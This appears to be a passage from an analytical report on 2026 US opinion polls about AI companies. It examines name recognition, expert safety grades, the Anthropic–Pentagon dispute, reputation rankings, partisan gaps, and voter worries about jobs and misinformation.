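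Recognition also depends on whether a survey names products or companies. In Verasight's survey, which listed products with the maker in brackets, 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Grok. In the Caltech survey, 74% of voters knew OpenAI and only 15% knew xAI, which makes Grok. The surveys differ in date and population, so the gap between 51% and 15% isn't exact, but it is far too large for those differences to be a likely explanation. It is not known whether co/efficient's August list named companies, products or both.

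Awareness of these companies varies widely between groups. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely than those with a high school education or less. Men were 25.5 points more likely than women to have heard of NVIDIA. Younger voters knew the AI companies better, while older voters were somewhat more likely to know the large technology firms. If a crosstab showed Anthropic doing better among Democrats, the reason might be that more Democrats have heard of it. An analyst would need to compare only voters who had heard of the company before concluding that Democrats think more highly of it.

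People can also have heard of a company without knowing enough to judge it. Slingshot Strategies named six AI companies along with their best-known products, and most respondents still had little to say because they could not tell the companies apart. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

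A voter who barely knows a company can mean several things by "I don't trust them". Mayer and colleagues argue that, before people have information about another party, their trust depends on a general readiness to trust, which varies from person to person and is fairly stable. A wary voter would give the same answer about any unfamiliar firm. Another may know nothing about the company but dislike the industry. A third may only mean that there is no reason yet to rely on the company. This absence of trust is much milder than distrust, which involves expecting the company to fail or deceive, and O'Neill would probably think it sensible. All three voters may well choose "none of these" on a form where the only other options are company names.

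### What "responsible AI" includes

Specialists mostly use "responsible AI" to mean the way companies build, test and govern AI. The overview of the responsible AI chapter in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers safety benchmarks (standard tests of a model's behaviour), companies' policies, government safety institutes and privacy. It also covers the unsettled question of who should be accountable for AI systems, the companies that develop them or the consumers who buy them.

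The Future of Life Institute's index is more concrete about what responsible AI development involves. Its reviewers grade companies using 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release, whether staff can safely report problems, and how the company governs military use.

Voters may have other concerns in mind. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared relying on AI so heavily that their own thinking would suffer. Anthropic sells AI, but it has little obvious reason to exaggerate those two fears. In the Slingshot Strategies survey, respondents with opinions about particular companies talked mainly about ethical conduct, privacy, surveillance, and whether the company put profit before the public good.

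The table shows how far an expert measure covers some of the meanings a voter might have in mind.

| What a voter hears | What the voter wants to know | Nearest indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Does the company check for dangerous abilities before release? | Dangerous capability evaluations, outside testing |
| Honesty | Does the chatbot tell the truth, and does the company admit mistakes? | Benchmarks that include honesty, incident reporting |
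| Privacy | What happens to my conversations? | User privacy |
| Jobs | Is the company selling a replacement for me? | None |
| Power use | Will its data centers raise my electricity bill? | None |

Two voters may agree on every fact about an AI company and still disagree about whether it is responsible. A company might test its models thoroughly, sell software that replaces office clerks and run that software in a data center that strains the local grid. A voter who takes "responsible" to mean "safe" could approve of the company, while a clerk who lives near the data center could call it irresponsible.

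### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Voters can also disagree when they are thinking of the same act. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different kind of reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that mass surveillance of Americans would be incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, because the law has not kept up with what AI can do. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were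 too unreliable to power them, though he thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

The department demanded that its suppliers accept "any lawful use". It said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, so the dispute could come down to what each side meant by "surveillance" and "autonomous" (Fortune, 2026). President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic and, Fortune reported, accused the company of endangering troops. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

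Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters taken that month. After hearing a short account of both positions, voters answered as follows:

| | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |
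| Voters from military families | 44% | 35% |

Some supporters of the Pentagon thought a company gives up its say once it takes public money. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker "saying you aren't allowed to use them right handed". But a Democrat in the Slingshot Strategies survey thought better of Anthropic than of its rivals after the refusal, saying, "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody."

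In Mayer and colleagues' model, integrity requires that a company keep to its principles and that the person judging it accept those principles. Both voters could agree that Anthropic kept to its principles under pressure. But one of them does not accept that a supplier may restrict what an elected government does within the law, so for that voter the company's firmness makes matters worse.

Party loyalty probably affected the answers as well. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 67% thought that technology firms have a duty to restrict what customers do with their products, even against the government's wishes. Among Republicans, 65% agreed, but only 43% supported a company's right to restrict its AI when the alternative was full military access for national security. In the Change Research survey, only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic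 against a named member of a Republican cabinet. The polls differ in wording and population, so the drop has more than one cause, but it suggests that many Republicans who like the idea of a responsible company that sets limits did not apply that idea to this case.

Responses also depended on how concrete the question was. Slingshot Strategies described Anthropic's refusal and asked about AI in warfare in general, and found wide opposition. When it then told respondents that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality expressed support.

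Some critics object that Anthropic works with the military at all. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index acknowledged Anthropic's two limits but criticised "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Amodei did not know how the military had used the company's system in one such strike, but argued that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. Voters could therefore lose confidence in Anthropic because it refused the Pentagon too much or too little, and a "none of these" answer would not distinguish between the two objections.

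### How experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026, a month before the voter survey. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, against fixed standards rather than against each other. Not every expert graded every area, and each could choose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score.

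The table shows some of these grades alongside the share of registered voters in the Caltech survey who had heard of each company. "Current harms" covers safety tests, privacy, military use and the record of real incidents. "Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Voters who had heard of it |
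|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B | 47% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | C | 74% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- | 96% (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ | at least 92% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F | not asked |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D- | not asked |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | F | 15% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | 42% |
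| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | not asked |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the index's scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points, though its grade appears as a C+ in one sentence of the index's results. If all seven experts graded an area, one expert raising one grade by 0.3 points would add about 0.007 to the overall score, so three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

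The evidence is also limited because it comes largely from what companies choose to publish, and the institute cannot verify their claims. A careful but secretive company would therefore get a worse grade than it deserves. The institute is also a campaigning group, and two of the 37 indicators reflect its position fairly directly. One is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

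A public ranking could look quite different even if voters were as well informed as the experts. The index doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft or Apple, which nearly all voters know, because it mainly covers developers of the most capable models. In March, about half of voters had not heard of the company with the best grade. Experts also gave weight to matters that few voters follow, such as who inside a company can stop a release. The index had no indicators for jobs, electricity or water, and the institute lists environmental damage among the harms its grades don't capture.

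Experts and the public seem to agree about some conduct. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. Respondents reacted with more hostility than to any other question, and did so across the usual political divides, although 13% had not heard of the incident. The experts cited the same kind of images when they gave xAI a failing grade on current harms.

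They may also agree that nobody has done well enough. No company got more than a C+, and the institute considers even the best far from adequate. If asked in August, one of its reviewers could have named Anthropic as the most responsible company but might still have answered "none of these" when asked which company could be trusted to develop AI responsibly.

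## How AI companies rate in other polls

Other polls from 2026 also found widespread distrust of the AI industry. About two thirds of people in competitive congressional districts had a bad opinion of AI companies as a group. The 2026 polls that rated companies individually, however, found large differences between them. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known companies.

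### The Axios Harris reputation ranking

The news site Axios and the polling firm Harris have ranked company reputations every year since 2019, and released the latest Axios Harris Poll 100 on May 19, 2026. Axios (2026) describes the method. Between December 15 and 22, 2025, Harris asked 6,226 adults to name the two companies with the best reputation and the two with the worst. The 100 companies named most often, for either reason, made the ranking. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, another 18,523 adults rated a few of these companies that they knew at least somewhat well. Harris combined each company's ratings, from about 325 respondents, into a single score.

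Harris uses the question about the best and worst reputations only to choose which companies to rate, so a company can make the list by being widely disliked. Giles, in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*, instead presents the whole ranking as the result of that question.

Axios reports that each person rated three companies on seven dimensions of reputation, but The Harris Poll says two companies and six dimensions. With 18,523 respondents and 100 companies, two ratings each would give about 370 per company, and three would give about 556. The stated 325 is closer to 370.

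The dimensions include trust, character, business trajectory and relevance, which means how meaningful and present a company is in society. Harris added relevance in 2026 and dropped growth, innovation, values and good causes. The last two were probably closer to what voters mean by "responsible". Harris reports that the new model changes company scores by 0.1 points on average. Larger increases and decreases for individual companies could cancel out in that average, so comparisons with earlier years need some caution.

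Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, came fourth in 2026, behind Chewy (a pet supplier), Toyota and Samsung. Anthropic was 15th in its first year on the list (The Washington Times, 2026). Giles reports that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet all had scores that Harris calls "very good", while respondents rated Meta, X and TikTok lower. Scores changed modestly from 2025. Day reports in *WHAT THE DATA SAY* that Meta gained 4.1 points and Microsoft lost 2.8, while more than half of the 100 companies improved.

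A low score for Meta or X is weak evidence of what people think of its AI, because people mostly know both companies for social media. X was already second from last in 2024, ahead of only the Trump Organization. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) attributed the decline of social media companies to misinformation, disputes over content moderation, privacy scandals and their leaders' personalities. Some voters would hold the same things against a company's AI, but the ranking doesn't measure how many.

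Anthropic's high position has a different problem, which is that only 47% of registered voters in the survey by Alvarez and colleagues had heard of the company. Its score doesn't show what the rest would think if they knew more about it. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) groups Anthropic with Toyota, Honda and Samsung as brands with which people have durable, reliable relationships, but a reliable product is only part of what "responsible AI" could mean.

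### Party gaps in the ratings

OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026, according to Axios's (2026) report on party gaps. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok have also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, and the average among the ten highest-rated companies of any kind was 2.3 points.

Party comparisons use small samples. If about 110 Republicans and 110 Democrats rated each company, and individual ratings had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 5 points for a party gap and about 7.5 for the change in a gap between two years. Applying the design effect of 1.68 from the Annenberg survey would raise these margins to about 7 and 10 points. OpenAI's gap and its growth exceed even the larger margins. Anthropic's measured gap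 is 1 point, but the true gap could easily be 5 points in either direction.

Axios found that companies with narrower partisan gaps generally had higher scores. This is partly arithmetic. If the two groups are of equal size, a company that scores 80 with one party and 68 with the other averages 74, compared with 80 if both parties had given it 80. Nvidia is an exception, with a widening gap and one of the best scores.

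Harris attributes the shift to Democrats becoming more worried about jobs and about the concentration of power in a few technology companies, while President Trump has embraced AI as a source of American economic strength. John Gerzema, Harris' chief executive, told Axios that the reputations of large technology companies had leaned left for a decade, and that all the AI firms except Anthropic had since moved right.

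Anthropic's narrow partisan gap may not have lasted. Harris collected its ratings up to March 3, around when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, so many respondents probably answered before the dispute became partisan. In the Change Research survey later that month, 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic. Taking a side in a dispute is different from rating a company, but a gap that wide would probably affect later ratings somewhat.

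The Harris Poll also reports that Democrats are significantly less likely than Republicans to trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. But on nearly the same subject, Ipsos found slightly more distrust among Republicans (86%) than Democrats (81%). The two firms may have used different answer scales or asked about different companies, since "tech companies" brings Apple and Amazon to mind while Ipsos asked about the companies developing AI. Or the parties may differ mainly in how they compare companies with the alternatives. In the Cicero Institute's poll, 32% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats trusted technology corporations most to develop AI, but the other choices included the government and scientists. A Republican could prefer corporations to both without trusting them much.

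If the same pattern held in August, many voters from both parties would have chosen "none of these," and the order of the companies would have differed between the parties. A breakdown of the August results by party would show whether it did.

### Opinions of AI companies as a group

Favourability polls usually put all AI companies into one question. *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a poll of people in competitive congressional districts for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. It found that 65% had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 66% for "Big Tech" and 76% for social media companies, which 17% viewed favourably. More Republicans viewed each type of company negatively than positively. Among independents, 21% could not rate AI companies, and probably even more would struggle to say which company acts responsibly.

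Navigator also asked people to choose between two descriptions of technology and AI executives. The first described them as "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics. The second described them as "successful entrepreneurs who have built popular products that people genuinely want". People chose the first by 65% to 22%. Each description combines several claims, so the 65% may include people who agree with only part of the first, such as those who think only that the executives have too much political influence.

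AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) approaches distrust in a different way. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US group that favours stronger regulation, and it polled 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It asked for favourable or unfavourable opinions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump only, so its poll can't rank AI companies. But several questions asked how much voters would leave to the companies:

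| What companies would do | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write their own safety standards and judge whether they meet them | 24% | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Choose whether to let the government test their best models before release | 22% | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| Test their own models, with the government stepping in mainly after problems | 20% | 15% | 24% | 23% |

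Between a fifth and a quarter of voters chose the company-led approach each time. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on safety standards, which is more consistent with Ipsos's results than with Harris's. But Democrats were 9 points less willing to let companies test their own models.

The 24% shows that few voters would leave safety standards to AI companies, but it is a poor estimate of how many trust them. Voters can trust a company and still reject self-regulation, just as people who like a restaurant usually still want health inspectors to visit it. AIPI also asked voters to choose between each company-led approach and a larger role for the federal government, so the answers depend partly on what voters think of the government. Respondents who distrusted both had to pick one or say "not sure".

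### The people who run the companies

Some polls ask about executives instead of companies. Johnson, a Harris Poll executive, concluded in TIME on October 21 that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. Five months earlier, Harris's reputation ranking had placed Nvidia fourth and Anthropic 15th. Both results can be right, because a company can earn a high reputation score through good products and strong growth even if voters doubt that its leaders serve society's interests.

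On November 13, YouGov asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). On O'Neill's view, a question about trust gets its meaning from the task someone is trusted to do, and "in general" removes that task. The question also groups together leaders whom respondents may view very differently. Someone who admires one executive and detests another has to average the two or rate whoever comes to mind first, probably the most famous.

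In August, CNBC and Generational Lab avoided that problem by naming nine technology leaders in a poll of people aged 18 to 34. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports the poll, which could distinguish between leaders, as a question about the whole group can't. But it covered only young adults, who have become more negative than the rest of the public. Gallup found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who had grown more sceptical of how businesses use it. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, published on August 14, also describes a survey in which young people were suspicious of leading figures in AI. A result for this age group would probably overstate distrust among registered voters, who are older on average.

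Opinions of Elon Musk depend heavily on the role people are asked about. When Slingshot Strategies asked what people thought of Musk owning Grok, 25% of the answers were at the positive end of the scale and 15% were strongly negative. When the firm asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks of AI, a majority did not. So some people who had no objection to Musk owning an AI company did not trust him to keep AI safe.

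### Reasons in voters' own words

The spring survey by Slingshot Strategies offers the best evidence of why someone might reject every company. Slingshot named xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic and Google, giving the main product of each except Palantir, and asked, "Do you have strong feelings, positive or negative, about any of these companies?" Most people had little to say. Because the question was about strong feelings, people with only a mild preference for Google, for example, would often not have mentioned it, even though it would be enough for them to pick Google from a list.

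Some respondents objected to how the whole industry behaves. A 41-year-old Republican in Colorado, quoted in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, said, "I don't think any company really thinks of whether they should." A 75-year-old Democrat in New Jersey thought many of the companies were trying to do good, but expected them to cut safety short for profit. Both could have chosen "none of these" in August, though for different reasons. A few others said that even the people who build AI don't seem to be in control of it.

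Other respondents distinguished between companies. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses, and xAI drew the most negative mentions. Several people praised Anthropic for its stand against the Pentagon, and Slingshot found that praise in both parties. This is compatible with Anthropic's low Republican support in the Change Research poll, because Slingshot could report praise from both parties even if only a few Republicans approved.

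The order of the questions affects how to interpret some of these comments. If the interviews followed the order in which Slingshot presents its results, people judged the six companies before they heard about Grok's sexualised images or the military's deal with OpenAI, so the early comments would reflect what they already knew. A later comment, in which a Democrat in Ohio called OpenAI "traitors to humanity", followed a question stating that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and signed with OpenAI instead. That question gave respondents both the facts and a contrast between the companies.

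Spoken answers are good at revealing reasons a pollster hadn't thought of. They are less reliable for counting how many people hold each reason, because someone who doesn't mention privacy may still care about it, and the firm has to decide which category a rambling answer belongs in.

### Trust in AI and trust in its makers

*AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, a report that Euronews (2026) published on August 20, most directly compares trust in AI with trust in the people behind it. It uses surveys from both sides of the Atlantic to describe a public that is wary of AI and trusts the people promoting it even less. American polls show the same pattern, although the size of the difference depends heavily on how the questions are worded.

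In March 2026, 21% of respondents told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. The results had barely changed since April 2025. In June, 45% of adults in the Verasight survey agreed that they trust AI tools to give them accurate information. The gap between 21% and 45% is smaller than it looks, because a person who trusts a chatbot with recipes but checks its medical advice could answer "some of the time" to Quinnipiac and still agree with Verasight's statement.

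In the Verasight survey, 27% thought AI companies do more good than harm, 18 points lower than the share who thought so of AI tools. This is the safest comparison because the same people answered both questions. The gap between Quinnipiac's 21% and the 15% who trusted the companies in the Ipsos survey is much smaller and could come entirely from the wording.

It makes sense for people to trust the tools more than the companies. Users can check a chatbot's answers and stop using it if it keeps getting things wrong, but they can't see what a company does with their data or how carefully it tests its next model.

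### How a well-regarded company can lose to "none of these"

The same company can do much better in one poll than in another, depending on what each measures. The table shows the reputation ranking alongside two other measures. YouGov (2026) asked adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they liked or preferred using most. Verasight asked which AI tools people had heard of, and the last column gives the share who had not heard of each.

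| Company and product | Reputation, 2026 | Preferred by AI users | Adults who had not heard of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | 15th | 6.1% | 49% |
| Alphabet, Gemini | "very good" | 18.2% | 17% |
| Microsoft, Copilot | "very good" | 8.2% | 34% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 68th | 33.7% | 10% |
| Meta, Meta AI | less favourable | under 6.1% | 33% |
| X, Grok | less favourable | under 6.1% | 49% |

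OpenAI's product was by far the most popular, with more than five times as many fans as Anthropic's, but OpenAI ranked much lower than Anthropic on reputation. OpenAI would have had an advantage in August if voters took the question to mean "Which company do you like best?", while Anthropic might have done better, among voters who knew it, if they judged conduct. The YouGov result also shows how widely answers can spread across a list, since even among recent users of AI, the favourite tool got only about a third of them.

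An invented example shows how a company with a good reputation can get a small share of the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know company A, and all 40 rate it 80 out of 100, a high score on the Harris scale. A pollster then asks all 100 which company on a list is the most responsible with AI. The 60 who don't know company A don't choose it. Of the 40 who do, 12 choose it, 12 choose a rival they rate at 82, and 16 choose "none of these" because they admire the company in general but think no one is careful enough with AI. If 18 of the other 60 also choose "none of these", that answer beats company A by 34% to 12%, even though everyone who knows company A rates it highly.

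The two results in this example differ for three reasons. Harris leaves out people who don't know a company, but they count against it when voters choose from a list. Being a voter's second choice raises a company's average rating but doesn't help it when voters can pick only one. And a voter who thinks well of a company overall may apply a stricter standard to its AI. Harris also ranks AI companies against airlines, clothing retailers and broadcasters, so 15th place means that Anthropic compares well with American business in general, not that people think it has met any particular standard for AI.

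### Which results bear on the August survey

Most of the main results measure either distrust of the industry or differences between companies, while Quinnipiac's concerns trust in the tools.

| Poll | When | Who | What it measured | Main result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | February to March 2026 | 18,523 adults | Reputation of companies people know | Anthropic 15th, OpenAI 68th | Company differences |
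| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Adults | Trust in AI's information | 76% hardly ever or only some of the time | Trust in the tools |
| Slingshot Strategies | March to April 2026 | 1,087 adults | Strong feelings about six companies | Most had little to say; Palantir and xAI drew the most criticism | Company differences |
| AIPI | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Who should lead on safety standards | 24% chose companies | General distrust |
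| Verasight | June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Whether AI companies do more good than harm | 27% thought they do | General distrust |
| Boudreau | Published July 2026 | People in competitive districts | Opinion of AI companies | 65% unfavourable | General distrust |
| Johnson | Published October 2026 | Voters | Trust in AI leaders to serve society | Most do not trust them | General distrust |

The evidence of general distrust is strong because pollsters with different interests found it by asking different questions. AIPI and Navigator both favour tighter control of technology companies, so their results alone would deserve some suspicion. Harris sells research to companies and has little reason to exaggerate distrust of them. None of these polls shows that the same share of voters would reject every company on a list.

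The evidence of differences between companies is weaker. It rests mostly on the Harris scores, which cover only people familiar with each company, and on a limited number of spoken comments in the Slingshot survey. The 53-place gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is unlikely to be due to chance. But the ranking doesn't show that voters in August would have put Anthropic ahead, because about half of them may not have recognized its name.

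Polls from before August are the better guide to what voters thought when co/efficient interviewed them. Johnson's essay appeared on October 21, Millman published the survey showing bipartisan distrust of large technology companies on November 2, and YouGov asked its question about AI leaders on November 13. By then voters had heard several more months of argument about AI and data centers during the midterm campaign, some of it from candidates who gained by attacking the industry, so later polls could show more distrust than existed in August. Verasight had already reported distrust in June, and Boudreau in July.

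## Worry about jobs and misinformation

Voters' main concerns about AI in the August survey were jobs, misinformation, and water and electricity costs. Naming a concern to a pollster does not show how much it matters to the voter. A voter can worry a lot about AI but give it low salience, meaning that it ranks low among their priorities.

### Worry and salience

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

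A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two priorities. Another 2% or so thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, though because of rounding the share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Among all other voters, about 6% put AI in their top two. Expecting AI to end humanity therefore seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

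These voters may still care about AI. They could choose only two issues, and AI competed with matters such as the cost of living. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from a firm that tests Democratic campaign messages, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues. If voters spread two choices evenly over a list that long, each issue would get about 5%. Blue Rose also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

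Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two most exposed to AI. But two industries are not much evidence, and manufacturing had lost jobs to machines long before current AI systems.

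*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 that offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of three petitions on AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% signed on the petition website. The researchers also showed some participants a fictitious politician's statement about the technology. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points, which may help explain why parties had said so little about AI. However, the experiment took place well before the 2026 midterm campaign.

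### How a list of concerns shapes the answers

Narrative Strategies (2026) surveyed 1,033 registered voters online in June and asked, "Which of the following, if any, concerns you about AI?" Respondents could select any number of answers.

| Concern | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, scams or fake content | 59% | 61% | 58% | 54% |
| Privacy | 50% | 54% | 48% | 46% |
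| Lost jobs or changed livelihoods | 48% | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| Unsafe or unhealthy use by children and teenagers | 46% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| Humans losing control of powerful AI | 46% | 44% | 50% | 40% |
| Bias, mistakes or unfairness | 34% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Not especially concerned | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |

Narrative Strategies did not include electricity or water in its list. Respondents could write in another concern, but only 1% did; people rarely write in an answer when a list already offers several that fit. Two months later, electricity and water were among the main concerns in the August survey. Some voters may have changed their minds over the summer, but the difference is more likely because co/efficient asked about utilities and Narrative Strategies did not.

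The way a survey groups concerns can also affect how they rank. "Misinformation, scams, or fake content" covers a forged campaign video, a phone call in a cloned voice and a chatbot's wrong answer. A voter who fears only one of these would tick the same box as a voter who fears all three. If the firm had listed them separately, each might have scored below privacy or jobs.

When the same respondents were asked separately whether AI could become too powerful or widely used to control, 73% were concerned, compared with the 46% who had ticked loss of control on the list. The separate question was broader, which may explain part of the 27-point difference. It also required an answer from everyone, and the 73% includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned; 35% were "very" concerned. Pew's experiments also found higher percentages when people were asked about each item separately than when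 they chose from a list.

Voters in this poll were almost as likely to choose a catastrophic danger, loss of control (46%), as an immediate one, jobs (48%). The gap could be much wider if they had to choose only one of the two. Suppose 30% of voters chose both, and four fifths of these would pick jobs if forced to choose. Jobs would then have 42% and loss of control 22%, so the gap would grow from two points to 20 even though no one's views had changed.

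Wording could also affect how many people choose the catastrophic answer. "Losing control" includes failures that hurt nobody, while "extinction" describes a single outcome that many people find hard to imagine. Someone may think a catastrophe is unlikely but worry about it because it would be so bad. A poll about likelihood would count that person as unconcerned, while a poll about worry would count them as concerned.

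Closed questions can also make opinions look more definite than they are. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 66% of those who had read no political statement predicted that AI would reduce employment. When the same group described the likely effects of AI and automation on the labour market in their own words, 37% of the answers were pessimistic, 23% balanced and 11% optimistic. Another 30% were either "don't know" or unclassifiable. Writing takes more effort than choosing a number, so some of the people in that 30% probably did have a view.

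However, people also bring up jobs and misinformation when they aren't given a list of dangers. When Slingshot Strategies asked people how they felt about AI in general, the most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

The Narrative Strategies poll surveyed volunteers from an online panel, who may have been friendlier to AI than voters in general. Of those surveyed, 55% viewed AI favourably and 37% unfavourably. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports an April poll for Fox News that sampled randomly from a voter file and found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable. The two months between the polls and their different wording could explain some of the difference. But if the online panel overrepresented heavy AI users, its figures for concern may be too low.

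### The country's jobs and one's own

Polls agree that most Americans expect AI to be bad for employment. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of adults expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Napolitan News Service's *Voters Split on What AI Means for America* (2025) found that 77% of registered voters were concerned in December 2025 that AI would take jobs. Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. The New Republic describes a survey of working-class registered voters by Working Families Power and the Justice Research Fund that asked about both jobs in general and respondents' own jobs.

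| Poll | Who | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Number of job opportunities | 70% fewer, 7% more, 18% not much difference |
| Balara, April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | Effect on US job creation | 56% hurts, 21% helps, 21% no difference |
| Napolitan News Service, December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | AI taking jobs | 77% concerned, 22% not |
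| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 people | Industries disappearing faster than new ones appear | 77% concerned, 19% not |
| The New Republic | 2,511 working-class voters | US job losses | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 800 employed adults | Own job becoming obsolete | 30% concerned, 69% not |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 people | Respondent or family member losing a job to AI within a year | 56% concerned, 38% not |
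| The New Republic | 2,511 working-class voters | Own job, household income or jobs of people close to them | 62% worried |

Voters can worry about AI taking jobs without expecting fewer jobs overall. In the Napolitan poll, 49% thought that AI would not create more jobs than it eliminates over the long term, 27% thought it would, and 24% were unsure. At least 28% of voters were therefore concerned that AI would take jobs but did not rule out that it would create more than it eliminates. They may have been thinking of the people who would still lose out, such as a clerk who can't move to another city for a new job.

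In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete. These answers could be consistent, because workers who expected AI to eliminate one job in ten would predict fewer jobs but could still reasonably think their own was probably safe. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, offers a psychological explanation, that people are readier to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out. Quinnipiac did not ask how many jobs people expected to disappear, so the poll cannot show which explanation matters more.

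The same pattern appears outside employment. In the Fox News poll, 30% said AI hurts their own lives, 26% that it helps, and 43% that it makes no difference. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 52% expected AI to do more to hurt than help society over the next ten years, but only 26% expected this for themselves.

More people report worry when a question also covers their relatives. If 30% of workers worry about their own job, and partners' worries are unrelated, 51% of two-earner couples would include at least one worried person (1 − 0.7²). Partners probably tend to share worries, which would lower the figure, but much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 30% and Blue Rose's 56% could still come from including family in the question.

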